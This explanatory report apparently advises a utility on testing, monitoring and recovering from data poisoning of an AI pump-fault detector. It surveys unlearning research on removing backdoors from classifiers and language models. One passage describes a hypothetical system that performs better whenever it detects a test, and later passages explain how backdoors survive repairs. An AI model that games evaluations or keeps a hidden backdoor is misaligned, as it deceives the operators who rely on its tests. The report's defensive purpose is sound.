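Deliberately picking test cases distorts the overall score, but the utility can correct this by weighting each group's score by its share of real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester would measure 94% accuracy with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with 100 cats and 900 dogs. Weighted by the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%.

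If the vendor hosts the model, the utility should send test recordings through the normal connection, mixed with live readings. Otherwise the vendor or the model might process them differently. deVadoss considered a system that fails 6% of the time in ordinary use but 60% less often on any case it detects as a test. If it detected every test case, it would wrongly pass a 400-case test with a 5% failure limit 74% of the time. If the test cases were drawn secretly from ordinary use, it would wrongly pass 0.2% of the time.

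### At each update

A test result holds only for the exact version tested. deVadoss counts a change to the model, its prompts, its tools or its memory as a new configuration, which needs a new test. The utility should therefore turn off automatic updates, keep a copy of the version it accepted, and treat each new version as a new product. But security fixes may then arrive late, unless the vendor agrees to deliver them separately from model changes.

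Before switching, the utility can run the old and new versions side by side for a month, with only the old one affecting maintenance. Suppose they give different answers on 20 of the month's 2,000 readings. A technician checks those 20 pumps and finds six failing ones that the old version caught and the new one missed. The utility would probably miss a difference of six in 2,000 if it tested each version's accuracy separately. Running them side by side gives it a list of the six pumps, so it can check whether they are all the same model.

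If the two versions were equally good at finding faults, each such disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. The chance that all six went against the new version would be (1/2)⁶, or one in 64. The comparison will miss the poisoning if the old version is already poisoned in the same way, or if no reading that month contains the trigger. Replaying stored recordings of past failures through both versions covers more cases with almost no extra work.

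The more updates an operator tests, the more likely it is that a bad version will pass. deVadoss simulated sequences of 24 tests, equivalent to six years of quarterly updates. About 30% of the versions had a failure rate exactly at the limit and should not have passed. When the standard stayed the same, at least one of these versions passed in 23% of the sequences. Making the standard stricter after each test cut that to 1%, but only 21% of the good versions passed. Few operators could accept that, so a fixed standard with continued checks after installation is more realistic.

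### While the system is in use

Independent measurements can reveal errors that don't show in the detector's own output. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensor readings, such as temperature or voltage, and against their own senses. A worn bearing often runs hot, and relabelling vibration recordings can't change a thermometer's reading. But some faults produce little heat, so a normal temperature doesn't prove that the pump is sound.

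A second detector trained on another vendor's data can catch a backdoor when it takes effect, because a model that never learned the trigger should still recognise the failing pump. If each detector missed 10% of failing pumps independently, both would miss only 1%. But their errors are unlikely to be independent. If half of each detector's misses are faults too quiet for either to pick up, both will miss more than 5%. The two vendors may also have started from the same base model. Using two vendors resembles partition voting but lacks its guarantee, because the operator can't tell whether the datasets overlap. A second detector also adds work for technicians, who would have 100 false alarms a month to investigate if each detector raised 50 on different pumps.

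A cheaper check is to have a technician examine 20 pumps a month, chosen at random from those the detector called healthy. If all 240 pumps examined over a year are sound, probably fewer than 1.25% of the pumps it called healthy are failing, provided the detector didn't change during the year.

The agencies also want operators to set thresholds at which they return to conventional automation or manual work. The utility should put its limits in the existing pump controller, where the AI product can't change them. The controller could stop any pump whose vibration or bearing temperature is dangerously high, even if the detector classifies it as healthy. These limits protect people and prevent the worst damage, but they may stop the pump only when the bearing is nearly destroyed.

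The utility can also set limits on the detector's output. The detector normally raises about 100 alarms a month, give or take ten, so the utility might return to its old inspection schedule if the count falls below 70 or rises above 130. Six missed pumps would not push the count outside that range, so every pump also needs a maximum time between inspections that applies even if the detector reports the pump as healthy.

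The utility can return to manual work only if its staff still know how to do it. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose those skills. The utility therefore has to pay for regular practice, and it should keep the old inspection forms and instruments.

### After a suspected poisoning

The utility should first preserve evidence, because reinstalling the software may destroy it. It should copy the model files, settings, logs and update notices, record their hashes, and keep the copies where the vendor can't change them. A customer of a hosted service has no model files, and the vendor could replace the model overnight, so the customer's own log of inputs and answers may be the only evidence.

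Keeping the inputs takes little storage. A one-minute recording at 20,000 samples a second, with two bytes per sample, takes 2.4 megabytes, so a month of 2,000 recordings takes less than five gigabytes.

The utility can then go back to an earlier version of the detector, but it has to choose one that predates the poisoned data. If the June version missed a failing pump and the March version raises an alarm on the same stored recording, March is a reasonable choice. If both versions miss the failure, the utility should work without the detector until it finds out why.

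The utility also has to find the decisions that the bad version affected. Six months of use would produce about 12,000 readings, too many to check by hand. The utility can replay them through the earlier version or a second detector and inspect the pumps where the answers differ. It should start with the pumps whose failure would do the most harm, even if the answers agree. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise adding AI failures, and ways to bypass or replace the AI system, to existing incident plans. A utility that has done so won't have to work out these steps during an emergency.

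Repairing the model is the developer's job. When the training database fails its integrity check, NSA advises a comprehensive audit to find every modification. The developer then removes the bad records and trains a new model from a version that predates them. This may take hours for a pump detector, but it could cost millions of dollars for a large language model, which makes a shortcut attractive.

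### Can a developer remove bad data without retraining?

Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. This is easy for some simple models. In the small pump detector, the healthy readings were 2, 3, 4 and a mislabelled 8, which add up to 17. Subtracting the 8 leaves 9, and dividing by three gives 3, the same average as if the 8 had never been included.

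Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of subtraction in *Forgetting by Rewriting* to larger models that depend on the data only through sums. The updated models matched retrained ones in all 2,400 deletion requests they tested. But with features designed entirely by hand, the models were only 49% accurate on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs. A deep network has no such sums, because each training step depends on all the earlier ones, so developers have to use approximate methods.

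In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each one every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier and GPT-2, with 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data poisoned. No method matched retraining across all the attacks.

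Some methods worked well against attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. One such attack had reduced the image classifier's score to 81.7%. Further training on the clean data raised it to 87.7%, while retraining gave 89.2%. But the same method usually failed against attacks on chosen targets. Two other methods damaged the classifier so badly that it did no better than guessing.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than the same number of clean ones do, so a short correction doesn't move them all the way back. Poisoned examples also move the parameters in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so more clean training does little to reverse the change.

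Real developers would rarely have a full list of the poisoned examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found that in tests where 1% of the data was poisoned, even full retraining failed when the developer had identified only 80% of the bad data, because the rest was enough to teach the model the same fault. One unlearning method removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of the poison had been identified, but it reduced overall accuracy and failed completely when the bad data consisted of swapped labels. *Delta-Influence* (2024) tries to find the rest of the poison by tracing bad outputs back to the training examples behind them, which again requires the training data.

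Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a repair can suppress a backdoor without removing it. They tested three backdoors in an image classifier, with 10% of the poisoned images behind each one identified. Retraining without those images left the backdoors working 76% to 100% of the time. Editing a single layer of the network cut that to between 1.5% and 7.8%, with almost no loss of accuracy, but earlier layers still responded to the trigger. After an edit to the last layer, one training step on 120 clean and eight poisoned images restored the backdoors almost completely. In a clean model given the same step, the triggers worked only 1% to 2% of the time.

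They also proved that no test of a model's answers can establish that the data's influence is gone. For any model, someone could build another that gives identical answers but keeps all the old internal features, disconnected from the output. The backdoor came back only after more poisoned training, so this matters a great deal if the vendor retrains every month on a feed from the same source, and less if the operator never trains the model again. A better check compares the model's internal layers with those of several models retrained without the bad data, but this takes more computation than the single retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid.

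More encouragingly, removing one backdoor can sometimes suppress another. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of several language models and trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. A short period of further training on clean text removed none of the backdoors.

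The researchers suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that a similar method eliminated existing backdoors from language models. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that its method thoroughly removes a wide range of backdoors, but the method has not yet been extended to language models and has difficulty when the backdoor resembles the model's normal task.

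Unlearning can also introduce a new error. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes how a common method of training the model to do badly on the poisoned examples can redirect a trigger to a different class. A pump detector repaired this way might stop classifying a failing pump as healthy but report the wrong fault instead. An operator whose vendor offers such a repair should accept it only as a stopgap and ask for a new model trained on clean data.

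### What each measure costs

A small utility should start with the log, the manual fallback and the limits on what the detector controls, because these need no AI specialists and work no matter what caused the error. The figures below assume 2,000 readings a month.

| Measure | Main cost | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vibration limit instead of AI | Later warning of some faults | Any operator |
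| No power to cancel inspections | Much of the labour saving | Any operator |
| Independent acceptance test | 59 confirmed failures, with none missed, to rule out a miss rate above 5% | A small utility may have to pool records |
| Side-by-side update | A month's delay and perhaps 20 inspections | Any operator whose product lets it keep the old version |
| Second sensor | Equipment and upkeep for each pump | A small utility, on its most important pumps |
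| Second vendor's model | Another licence and up to twice the false alarms | Mostly larger operators |
| Random checks of "healthy" pumps | 20 inspections a month | Any operator |
| Safety limits and manual fallback | Controller changes and regular practice | Any operator |
| Log of inputs and answers | Under five gigabytes of storage a month | Any operator that can record its own inputs |
| Retraining without the bad data | The training data, a search for all the poison and a full training run | The developer; cheap for a small model |
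| Unlearning with internal checks | Data, parameters, specialists and several retrained models for comparison | Large developers |
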